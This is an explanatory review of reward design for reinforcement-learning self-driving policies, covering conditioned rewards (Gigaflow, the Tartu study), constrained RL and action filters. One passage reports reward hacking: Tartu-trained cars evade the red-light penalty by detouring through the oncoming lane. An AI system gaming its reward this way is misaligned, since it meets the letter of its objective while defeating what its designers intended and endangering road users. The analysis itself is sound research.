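*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studied three V-Max cars with the same network and training data but different rewards. Two had the safety and navigation rewards. The third had a "complete" reward that added smaller comfort and speed terms and a penalty when time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

The complete reward did not hurt performance. Cars trained with it finished 97.44% of scenes without a failure, compared with 97.26% for the navigation reward, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The behaviour reward had more than twice the comfort bonus and an extra bonus for speed. The drop in performance under that reward therefore probably came from the size of its speed and comfort bonuses rather than the number of terms.

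The networks use attention, which gives each piece of the input a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. The input describes the car, nearby vehicles, the road, the traffic lights and the planned route.

| Reward | Attention to the route | To the road | To other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7.1% | 63.2% | Not reported |
| Navigation | 33.5% | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Complete | 16.4% | 52.1% | 5.6% |

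The pattern makes sense because a car with no incentive to follow its route has little use for information about the route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues propose that designers could use these measurements to check whether a reward has taught the car to monitor the right things.

They also claim that the time-to-collision penalty makes cars more watchful when nothing dangerous is happening, but the evidence is weak. The car with the complete reward paid more attention to other vehicles during calm periods in 16 of 26 scenes, and less or about the same in the other 10. This split could easily arise by chance. The headline figure of 151% more attention averages only the 16 scenes that fit the claim, one of which had an increase of 564%. The complete reward also contains comfort and speed terms, so the penalty may not be responsible for any increase.

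The figures for the safety reward come from only three scenes, which are very unlikely to be typical. The car crashed in two of them, but in the full test, cars with that reward completed nearly 97% of scenes without a failure. Attention weights also don't prove that a piece of information influenced the car's decision.

### Adding one penalty at a time

A reward can stay simple in form while covering more rules. In *MindDrive*, the car gets +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a penalty event, which also ends the drive, and 0 for everything else. The car had already learned to drive by imitation, so it didn't need much guidance from the reward. Without discounting, trying to pass a parked van earns more on average than waiting forever if the car succeeds more than half of the time. Under CaRL's reward, it only has to succeed about 10% of the time.

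The experiment started from the imitation-trained car and introduced the penalty events one after another:

| Penalty events | Success rate | Overtaking | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 49.30% | 66.67% | 60.00% |
| Collisions | 50.70% | 71.11% | 60.00% |
| Also red lights | 51.47% | 57.77% | 68.97% |
| Also leaving the road or route | 51.85% | 73.33% | 65.00% |
| Also stop signs | 55.09% | 75.56% | 68.33% |

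Adding the red-light penalty cut success at overtaking by about 13 percentage points, although overtaking has no obvious connection to traffic lights. *MindDrive* attributes the drop to conflicting reward signals. The car may have learned to stop more readily in general, which would fit both the drop and the improvement in emergency braking. Adding a penalty for leaving the road or route then more than reversed the drop.

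The overtaking scores match whole numbers of successes out of 45 routes, so the drop was probably from 32 routes to 26. With so few routes, some or all of the drop may be noise. The overall success rate rose with every addition, but most increases were under 2 points. A designer who tested only the red-light penalty and looked only at the overall success rate would have missed a possible problem with overtaking, the skill closest to passing a parked van.

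### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

All of these cars faced much the same kind of traffic in testing as in training. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested cars in different traffic from that used in training. They trained the cars by self-play for 100 billion steps, counted across all cars. One group had a simple reward with terms for reaching a goal, colliding and leaving the road. Another had a complex reward that also covered comfort, lane position, speed and reversing. The test used 1,000 crowded Waymo scenes, chosen for situations such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic.

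The simple reward gave these results:

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions caused by the car | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cars trained the same way | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Rule-based cars that follow their lane | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Cars that imitate human driving | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The trained car almost never caused a crash when driving among cars of the same kind, but it caused eight times as many crashes among rule-based cars. The figure for replayed recordings exaggerates the problem because recorded cars can't react to the trained car. Rule-based cars do react, so this doesn't explain the crashes among them.

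The complex reward showed the same weakness, with a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. More training didn't close the gap for either reward. A car trained only with copies of itself can learn to rely on how those copies give way, and neither reward discourages that.

This comparison doesn't establish that the extra terms made the gap larger, because the complex reward also multiplied the fixed part of the collision penalty by six, from 0.5 to 3. Distelzweig and colleagues see more promise in varying the reward weights during training, which exposes cars to a wider range of driving styles. The next section covers this approach.

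The simple reward also led to uncomfortable driving. A reward can safely leave out a behavior only if the car will do it anyway. On nuPlan, self-play cars with this kind of simple reward scored 67.2 in reactive traffic, with a comfort score of 39, while CaRL scored 90.6, with a comfort score of 89. Both rewards are simple by their designers' standards, but CaRL's includes factors for comfort and near misses, and CaRL trained in nuPlan's own traffic.

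Distelzweig and colleagues handled comfort outside the reward. Their hybrid planner generates 15 paths with hand-written rules and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. If every path scores zero, for example because the lane is blocked and the rules can't change lanes, the planner uses the policy trained with the simple reward. It briefly simulates that policy's eight most likely actions and picks the one that scores best.

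In the crowded scenes with rule-based traffic, the hybrid caused collisions in 0.5% of drives, compared with 4.0% for the learned policy alone. It was also more cautious, reaching 66.7% of its goals, compared with the learned policy's 80.2%. Replayed traffic remained difficult, with collisions in 14.6% of drives.

In the parked van example, this moves the exception out of the reward. The rules keep the car in its lane as long as it can make progress there, and the learned policy takes over only when it can't. The planner still has to recognise a blocked lane, but it does so by checking whether any ordinary path works, so the designer doesn't have to list the situations in advance.

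## Training one policy on many reward weightings

In most of the designs covered so far, the designer chooses one set of reward weights, and changing a weight means training the car again. Reward conditioning trains a single policy on many weightings and makes the weighting one of the policy's inputs. It usually works like this:

1. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws random penalty weights for every car. One car might lose 0.1 points for a collision and another 3.
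2. Each car receives its own weights as extra inputs, alongside its usual observations. It can't see the weights of other cars.
3. All the cars drive together and share one neural network, which learns from all of their experience. Each car's return uses that car's own weights.
4. After training, someone fixes the weights, and the car drives accordingly.

In symbols, a car with the weights w earns

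R_w = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(s, a)

and training looks for a policy π(a | o, w) that earns a high return on average over the random draws of w, where o is the observation. As noted earlier, a policy that didn't receive w would learn to drive for the average weighting.

The weights in a situation-aware reward depend on the scene, but here they stay the same for a whole drive. Each car therefore learns from a conservative reward, and the policy covers many such rewards. A designer, a passenger or other software sets the degree of caution.

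That software could combine the two ideas by lowering the lane weight whenever a van blocks the lane. But a policy trained with constant weights estimates future rewards as if the current weights will last. While passing the van, it wouldn't account for the full lane penalty coming back a few seconds later, so it might return to its lane too slowly.

### Two collision weights at a junction

Suppose a car has to turn across oncoming traffic. It loses 0.01 points for each second of waiting, and a crash at v metres per second loses w(1 + 0.1v) points, where w is its collision weight. At 10 metres per second, that is 2w. The table gives the expected loss for three gaps in the traffic, with invented crash risks:

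| Gap | Wait before it comes | Crash risk | Expected loss, w = 0.1 | Expected loss, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | None | 5% | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 6 s | 5 s | 1% | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 9 s | 20 s | 0.1% | 0.200 | 0.202 |

The car with the low weight takes the 4-second gap, and the car with the high weight waits for the 6-second one. The choice switches at a weight of about 0.63. Neither car waits for the 9-second gap, which would take a weight above 8. If training drew weights only between 0 and 1, no setting would reliably produce a driver that careful.

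### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a conditioned policy in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Training used PPO and no human driving data. It covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

Reaching a goal or an intermediate waypoint earns 1 point. Ten settings in the reward vary from one road user to the next, including these:

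| Term | Range of weights in training | Safe setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Facing against the lane direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Distance from the lane centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |

A collision also deducts 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed, whatever the weight. The other settings include the penalty for reversing and how close the car has to get to its goal. The vehicle's size and handling vary too, so the same network controls lorries, cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

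Random reward weights produce different kinds of driver. Some are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Because a car can't observe other cars' weights, it has to handle all these kinds of driver. This discourages the policy from relying on others to give way, which was the weakness of the self-play cars in the previous section.

Randomising the weights may also help prevent freezing. Cars with low penalties have little reason to stand still, so they keep practising, and cars with high penalties use the same network, which learns from that practice. This resembles raising the crash penalty gradually, except that training covers every level at once. This is a conjecture, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomised the weights to produce varied traffic, not to prevent freezing.

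The same policy beat the best earlier systems on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 94 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymo scenes | 94.3 at most | 99.2 |

The training maps were stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's own, so nuPlan and the Waymo scenes are better tests of driving on unfamiliar roads than CARLA is. The Waymo score comes from a formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised for this comparison. One of its inputs is the collision rate, which was 0.43% for their policy and 4.59% for the best earlier learned policy.

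These scores don't isolate the effect of conditioning, because Gigaflow also trained on far more experience than the methods it was compared with. The CaRL version with added terms later scored 93.1 on nuPlan with a fixed reward and roughly a thousandth of Gigaflow's experience, although it trained in nuPlan's own traffic.

With every simulated car on the safe setting, the cars averaged 3 million km between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. American drivers average far less, roughly 800,000 km per police-reported crash. But the simulated cars shared the road only with others running the same cautious policy, and they had exact data on every car's position. They also perceived each vehicle as slightly larger than it was, which left a safety margin.

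### Patience at red lights

Gigaflow's red lights never last longer than 10 seconds in training, because discounting makes long waits unattractive. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. If a car has 4 points of reward just beyond a light, waiting 10 seconds reduces their discounted value by about 0.13 points, so a red-light penalty of 1 is easily enough to keep it waiting. A two-minute wait would reduce the value by about 1.3 points, and running the light would be the better choice even at the strictest weight, if there were no risk of a crash.

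Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained cars also wait at red lights that last much longer than those in training. They attribute this to the policy being reactive, meaning it has no memory. The hundredth second at a red light looks the same as the first, so the car repeats what it learned at short lights.

This solves the problem by changing the training environment rather than the reward. That would be harder for the parked van, since a designer can't guarantee that every van will leave within 10 seconds.

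### The Tartu study

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system for their city. They trained two small networks on a map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. The one that drove better in traffic, a Transformer (a network built around attention), trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

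The car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint. The collision penalty is w(1 + 0.1v), as in the junction example, with w drawn between 0 and 1. The penalties for leaving the road and running a red light have weights in the same range. A collision also ends the drive if the collision weight is at least 0.5.

The total collision penalty jumps at this threshold. Suppose a car crashes at 10 metres per second with six waypoints still to reach. With a weight of 0.49, it loses 0.98 points and can drive on. With a weight of 0.5, it loses 1 point plus the 1.5 points it could have earned from the waypoints, ignoring discounting. The lost waypoint reward acts as a hidden collision penalty and more than doubles the total, although the weight has barely changed.

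The researchers checked whether the weights really changed how the cars drove, using records from the last tenth of training:

- Cars with a very low off-road weight left the road more often than others. Above a weight of 0.25, however, raising it further made no difference.
- Pairs of cars with collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.
- At least one car with such a weight was involved in 49% of collisions. If pairs formed at random, such cars would appear in only 19% of pairs.
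- Cars told to prefer a position slightly left or right of the lane centre mostly drove there.

So conditioning produced a range of behaviour. When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's caution made little difference to the chance of a crash.

For the benchmarks, the researchers set every penalty weight to its maximum. The Transformer's driving scores on the three sets of CARLA routes were 29, 17 and 23, compared with Gigaflow's 93, 99 and 92. On the Waymo scenes, it collided in 2.2% of drives, about five times Gigaflow's rate.

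Collisions explain little of the gap in CARLA, where the Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by running red lights, ignoring stop signs and failing to finish routes. Some unfinished routes resemble the parked-van problem. The car pulled out to pass a vehicle, met oncoming traffic and braked, and then neither driver backed up. Three of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane.

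### Red lights and stop signs

About 84% of the 110 red-light violations inspected came from a mismatch between the reward's definition of a violation and CARLA's. The reward penalises a car for touching the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red when the car has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction. The reward doesn't penalise this second case, so the car isn't trained to avoid it.

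The other 16% were reward hacking, meaning the car earned reward in a way its designers did not intend. It went around the stop line through the oncoming lane. At the strictest setting, crossing the line on red loses 1 point, while each second spent facing the wrong way loses about 0.25, so a quick detour loses far fewer points than running the light directly.

Raising the red-light weight wouldn't help, because it would make the detour even better by comparison. The reward needs a different term, such as the extra junction penalty mentioned earlier.

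Gigaflow's cars rarely ran red lights, even though the Tartu researchers believe its reward treats red lights much as theirs does. Discounting may explain the difference. In Gigaflow, at the safe setting, a car loses about 0.28 points for one second in the oncoming lane at 10 metres per second, compared with 0.13 for a 10-second wait. If the Tartu cars had been trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a 10-second wait would have cut the value of everything beyond the light by 63%, and a detour could have been better than waiting.

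The stop-sign failures have a simpler cause. The reward has no penalty for driving past a stop sign without stopping, and stopping at an empty junction only delays the next waypoint. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers treated them all as give-way signs.

In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The car had learned to avoid collisions at junctions, and stopped only when it needed to avoid one.

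A further test supports this explanation. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning which car has priority.

The car learned to follow some rules without a dedicated penalty. In 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning in all but one. However, it stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. A collision penalty does not discourage a car from driving past someone who is standing still.

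The researchers haven't found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way correctly, so they can't easily reward it. They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers, an approach that *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines with self-play.

### Conditioned driving from camera images

Gigaflow and the Tartu cars receive exact positions instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* extends conditioning to a policy that drives from images. Training this policy directly by reinforcement learning would take too long, so the researchers first trained a small "teacher" policy that receives exact positions, then trained a larger "student" policy to imitate it from simple rendered images. Finally, they adapted the student's vision to real camera images.

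The student receives the same reward weights as the teacher it is copying. Without them, its training examples would include a cautious teacher braking and a bold one pulling out in what looks like the same scene, and it would have no way to tell which to imitate.

The terms for collisions, leaving the road, red lights and lane position use almost the same ranges as Gigaflow. For driving after training, the researchers chose a fixed "careful-driver" setting, which has the maximum weights of 3 for collisions and leaving the road and 1 for red lights. Several other choices differ from Gigaflow's:

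| Term | Range in training | Careful-driver value |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Progress along the lane | 0 to 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Time penalty while moving | 0 to 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
| Speeding | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The careful driver has no speeding penalty. Its speed limit in training is slightly above the human driver's top speed in the same scene, so this may matter less than it seems. Still, a passenger who selected "careful" would probably expect a penalty for speeding.

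On HUGSIM, a test that reconstructs real streets from recordings, the self-play student scored 38.5, and the same kind of network trained on human driving scored 35.7. In the hardest scenes, where other drivers behave most aggressively, the student scored 21.6 and the other network 32.5. The student gave way to these drivers and often got stuck. When it collided, its average speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the other network.

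This looks like a reasonable trade for a careful driver, but the researchers used one setting throughout. A bolder setting might have done better in the hardest scenes, and they could have tested one without more training.

### Who chooses the setting

In all three projects, the researchers chose the setting used for testing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also suggest tuning the weights until the policy drives as much like an ideal recorded driver as possible. Whoever picked that driver would then be deciding how cautious the car is.

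Letting passengers choose the reward weights is riskier. Varying the weights in training produces varied traffic, including drivers that are barely penalized for crashing, and the finished network can still drive like them. A software fault that set the collision weight to 0 could make a careful car drive recklessly. A manufacturer would need to restrict the weights to a narrow, tested part of the training range, and passengers shouldn't be able to lower the penalties for endangering other people.

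### Driving at the strict end

Training rarely samples the strictest combinations of penalty weights. The Tartu researchers set six weights to their maximum, but under their random draws, only about one car in three million would have had all six in the top tenth of their ranges. Gigaflow's safe setting puts five weights at the maximum, and about one car in 100,000 would have had all five in the top tenth. With up to 5.8 million road users in training at once, that is still a few dozen at any moment. A network can often generalise from nearby settings, so rarity alone doesn't explain the Tartu failures, but it is a reason to test the chosen setting thoroughly.

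A more cautious reward setting also doesn't always reduce crashes. Distelzweig and colleagues found that their policy collided slightly more often under the "cautious" setting than under the "normal" one, which had the same collision weight but a higher goal speed.

A strict setting can also bring back the problem of waiting behind the van. Suppose a Gigaflow car has one goal left, worth 1 point, and passes at 5 metres per second. On the safe setting, it loses about 0.6 points for 20 metres in the oncoming lane and 1.2 points for 40 metres. It should pass a single van but wait behind a longer obstruction if there is no other route. On the loosest setting, the 40-metre pass loses only about 0.002 points. Loosening the setting would get the car past but also weaken its incentive to stay out of oncoming lanes everywhere else.

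### Choosing the range of weights

Conditioning the policy on the reward weights saves the designer some work. After one long training run, they can compare hundreds of weightings by testing the same policy, instead of training a new one for each. But they still have to choose the reward terms and weight ranges before training, and Distelzweig and colleagues object that the effort merely shifts to searching over the weights.

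Changing the weights can't make up for a term missing from the reward, as the Tartu stop signs show. Most of a weight's range can also be useless, as with off-road weights above 0.25. In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random settings and ranked the parameters by how well they explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane came first, and the collision weight wasn't among the top six. This fits the earlier observation that a car can usually avoid a crash with little loss of reward.

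The top of the range also doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety. On Gigaflow's safe setting, a crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points. If goals are 100 metres apart, the car earns about 10 points per kilometre, so crash penalties would cancel its goal rewards at roughly one crash every 400 metres. But the trained cars went 3 million km between incidents. As with any fixed penalty, the designer has to measure the crash rate after training.

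## Safety as a constraint instead of a penalty

If a trained car crashes too often, its designer can raise the collision penalty and train it again. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue that this stops working once crashes are very rare, because the penalty has to be so large that the car can't learn from anything else. They conclude that safety needs rules outside the reward.

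### The variance argument

Suppose a drive without a crash scores between −1 and 1 points, depending on how well it goes, and a drive with a crash scores −r. A policy that crashes with probability p loses an average of pr points per drive to crashes. If p is one in a million and r is 1,000, that loss is a thousandth of a point, so a reckless policy that overtakes slightly more often would score higher than a careful one.

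The penalty therefore has to grow as crashes become rarer. Reckless driving can gain at most 2 points per drive, the difference between the worst and best ordinary drives, so a penalty of 2/p is always enough to offset that gain when the crash probability is p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for a penalty well above 1/p.

The variance measures how widely returns scatter around their average. It equals the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, and the average return lies no further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so

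Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With r = 1/p, the first term is 1/p and the second is less than 4, so the variance is roughly 1/p.

For p = one in a million, the penalty is 1 million points and the variance is about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁶)², or 1 million. The standard deviation is 1,000 points, although drives without a crash differ by at most 2 points. Estimating the average return to within about 0.1 points would take around 100 million drives, and the estimate would go out of date as the policy changed. It would take a million drives on average to see the first crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a stricter target of one accident in a billion.

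Learning algorithms usually reduce noise by subtracting an estimate of the expected return, as PPO does with its value function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this estimate is just as noisy because it depends on the same rare crashes.

### What a simulator changes

The argument assumes that crashes are as rare in training as on the road, but a simulator can show the car dangerous scenes far more often. Suppose one real drive in 10,000 contains a dangerous scene and the car crashes in 1% of those drives, so it crashes once per million drives. If half of all training drives contain a dangerous scene, the car crashes once in 200 drives. To keep the average the same as on real roads, training gives each dangerous drive 1/5,000 of its normal weight. A crash then counts as −200 points instead of −1 million, and the variance falls from 1 million to about 200.

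This works only if the simulator contains the right dangerous scenes and the designer knows how common they are. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) restates the variance problem and notes that much of the useful information comes from near misses as well as crashes. A risk term also uses near misses, which weakens another premise, that the car gets no warning before it crashes.

The argument also assumes that risky driving earns noticeably more. If it earned only 0.01 points more per drive, a penalty of 10,000 would be enough to deter a one-in-a-million risk. Behind the parked van, however, the car can lose its whole arrival reward by making the safe choice, so the argument still mostly holds there.

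Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose splitting driving into two parts. A learned policy chooses "Desires", such as a target speed, a position in or between lanes, and which vehicles to let through. A non-learned planner then finds the best path for those Desires, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted path. They tried this on a merge where traffic from both sides has to cross over, but they gave no crash figures and described the test as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

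### A limit on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the harm separate. The car receives a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ at each step, and training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

The cost might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, in which case d is roughly the highest acceptable share of drives that end in a crash.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12 with one that has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. If the cost limit is 8, only the second is allowed, though ordinary reinforcement learning would pick the first. A fixed penalty of more than about 2.9 points per unit of cost would also lead to the second policy, but a designer would have to know both policies in advance to work out that number.

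The most common method finds the penalty during training. It maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where the weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of drives it updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + α · (average cost − d))

The weight rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is within it. The learning rate α sets how fast the weight changes.

Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, started with λ = 100, a limit of 0.001 and α = 1. If 2 of the last 50 drives ended in a crash, the average cost is 0.04 and the new weight is

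100 + 1 × (0.04 − 0.001) = 100.039

If no drives crash, the first update lowers the weight from 100 to 99.999. Training lasted 2 million steps and updated the weight every 2,000 steps, or 1,000 times in total. A car that crashed in 4% of its drives throughout training would finish with a weight of 139, and one that never crashed would finish with 99. With these settings, the weight was similar to a fixed penalty of 100, added to the 100 points that the reward already subtracted for a crash.

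Their method had no crashes in tests of five of the six traffic scenarios. In the sixth, a highway, it crashed in 18% of drives, 180 times the limit of one crash in 1,000. It drove the roundabout without crashing but earned only 44 points there, compared with 118 for PPO, which crashed in 18% of its drives. Each test had 100 drives, too few to confirm that the method meets the limit.

The multiplier can also be unstable. For a policy whose average cost stays fixed, the best multiplier is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as possible if it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "bang-bang" switching and proposes a smoother response. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to damp the oscillations. Even if the multiplier eventually settles, the car can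 exceed the cost limit many times before then.

### The multiplier doesn't see the van

A Lagrange multiplier changes according to how well the policy has recently met the safety constraint, so it is not a situation-aware weight. At any given moment, the same value applies on an empty road, behind the van and behind the slow tractor. The car therefore always learns from a conservative reward, whose penalty the algorithm keeps adjusting.

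Suppose the car may enter the oncoming lane in at most 1% of its drives. If vans block its own lane in 1% of training drives, the car can pass all of them. If they block it in 2%, the multiplier rises until the car waits behind about half of them, even though passing each van is no more dangerous than before.

Knox and colleagues object to rewards that depend on how well the current policy drives, and the multiplier makes the training reward depend on this. The objection is weaker here because the designer's goal, defined by the original reward and the limit, stays fixed, and the multiplier is only a means of reaching it.

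In theory the multiplier could vary with the scene. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that it should depend on the state and the action, but uses a single number because that worked well enough in practice. With a varying multiplier, the algorithm would learn a situation-aware penalty without the designer having to list exceptions. One method in the junction test below works this way.

With a constraint, the designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but the variance problem remains because crashes are just as rare. If the limit is one crash per million drives, the algorithm needs several million drives to tell whether the car is meeting it. If reckless driving gains about a point per drive, the multiplier has to rise to around a million to deter it.

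### What an average allows

A limit on the average doesn't control how the harm is spread across drives. In the textbook example, a car could follow the riskier policy on three drives out of seven and the safer one on the rest. Its average cost would be exactly 8, and its average return would be about 78.6, higher than if it followed the safer policy every time.

The harm can also be concentrated in one kind of scene. Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 drives and vans block the lane in 1% of drives. A car that never crashed elsewhere could crash in 10% of its encounters with vans and still meet the limit. The reward function would even favor risking crashes there up to the limit, since the car gets no reward for waiting behind a van.

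A limit on average harm also doesn't account for how severe the harm is on any one drive. A policy that causes 0.01 units of harm on every drive has the same average as one that causes 10 units on one drive in 1,000 and none on the others. A designer can limit the worst outcomes instead of the average, or require safety in every state, but both are harder to learn or to check.

### Constrained driving in 2025 and 2026

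Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, compared a limit on risk with a penalty for the same risk. They estimated the chance of a collision with each nearby road user and multiplied it by the likely harm, scored from 0 to 1. Their overall measure combined the average risk, how unequally it fell on different people, and the worst possible harm. They trained on 1,300 recorded Waymo scenes and tested on 75 others.

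Because the cost was near zero most of the time, the algorithm also replayed events more often when it had predicted their reward or cost badly. This resembles a simulator that oversamples dangerous scenes.

| How training used the risk estimate | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| As a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| As a limit of 0.6, ordinary replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
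| As a limit of 0.6, extra replay of surprising events | 0.071 | 0.029 |

With ordinary replay, the limit did no better than the penalty, but results improved when Li and Okhrin combined it with the extra replay. Loosening the limit to 1.0 then raised the risk to others from 0.071 to 0.099, so the limit did affect the driving. However, the spread of individual results was about as large as the averages, and the figures are estimated risks, not collisions.

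In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The fully equipped car stayed behind the cyclist, which was the right choice with the other lane full, while the comparison policies tried to overtake. The paper doesn't describe what the car would do if the other lane were empty, which is the harder question for a cautious design.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) requires driving models with up to 7 billion parameters to avoid collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. In scenes like those used in training, both constrained versions clearly improved on the starting model, while unconstrained training didn't do so consistently. The multipliers failed to enforce the limits when the method applied them to the rewards, but the driving responded quickly when it applied them to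 the advantages, which compare each action's outcome with what was expected.

### Removing unsafe actions

An action filter removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If an oncoming car is close, for example, the filter might remove "move left" and leave "wait" and "creep forward". The policy then only has to learn which of the remaining actions earns the most reward, and a crash penalty becomes largely unnecessary. Some filters work after the policy chooses, replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

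Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) give an early driving example in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. They divided positions and speeds into a grid and calculated, for every state and action, the highest probability of reaching the goal without a collision. A filter allowed only actions with a probability above 0.9999. If none qualified, the car took a fallback action, such as braking hard.

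They tested each policy in 10,000 simulated drives:

| Scene | Policy | Collisions | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Random choice of safe actions | 0% | 77.1 |
| Pedestrian | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.63% | 22.7 |
| Pedestrian | Filtered reinforcement learning | 0% | 17.2 |
| Car | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 14.8 |
| Car | Filtered reinforcement learning | 0% | 22.4 |
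| Car and pedestrian | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Car and pedestrian | Filtered reinforcement learning | 0% | 28.5 |

Even random driving was safe with the filter, so the safety came from the filter, while learning made the car faster. The car with the filter was faster than the car without it when there was only a pedestrian to avoid, but slower in the two scenes with another car.

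Bouton and colleagues also varied the collision penalty, which later driving papers rarely do. Reaching the goal earned 1 point. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that still crossed in reasonable time, and with a penalty of 5 the car never left its starting position. At that penalty, ignoring discounting and time costs, crossing should have scored higher than staying put if the car crashed in fewer than about one in six attempts. The trained cars crashed in fewer than one in 100, so the learning process, rather than the reward, seems to have caused the freezing.

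A threshold of 0.9999 still allows one collision in 10,000 drives, a hundred times the one-in-a-million target used above. The guarantee also depends on the model of how other people move. Bouton and colleagues say the model must be conservative for the result to hold on real roads.

*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used a filter for lane changes on a simulated two-lane highway. The filter predicted whether nearby drivers would change lanes, looked 0.7 seconds ahead, and replaced any action that would bring the cars too close. Over 1,500 training epochs of one drive each, the filtered car had no collisions, while an unfiltered car crashed in 129 epochs (8.6%). The filtered car also learned much faster over the first 200 epochs, probably because crashes didn't keep cutting its drives short. By about the 800th epoch, the two cars had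 similar training returns.

The filter had an unusual advantage, though, because the simulated drivers followed the same model it used to predict them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues had fitted that model to one volunteer, and it matched 83% of that person's decisions. With the real volunteer on the road, the filter would have mispredicted about one decision in six.

They also kept the rejected actions in the training data, marked with a crash penalty, so that the policy could learn to avoid them. A policy trained without examples of unsafe actions and their consequences may depend entirely on its filter. Bouton and colleagues' car, for instance, had unreliable value estimates for dangerous states because it rarely visited them, so the filter had to stay on after training.

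Later work supports the finding about learning speed. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another lane-change filter. The agent trained with it avoided all collisions on recorded highway traffic and learned substantially faster than an unfiltered agent. When no safe action remained, the car switched to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. In the simple grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), filtered agents earned high rewards early and rarely broke the safety rule, while an unfiltered agent broke it throughout training.

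### Filters and limits at the same junction

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods at a simulated junction without traffic lights. Its filter tracks a safety margin around the car and lets it shrink by at most a certain share per step. For example, if the margin is 0.5 and the share is 20%, the next margin must be at least 0.4. The car can still approach another vehicle, but it must do so more slowly as the margin shrinks.

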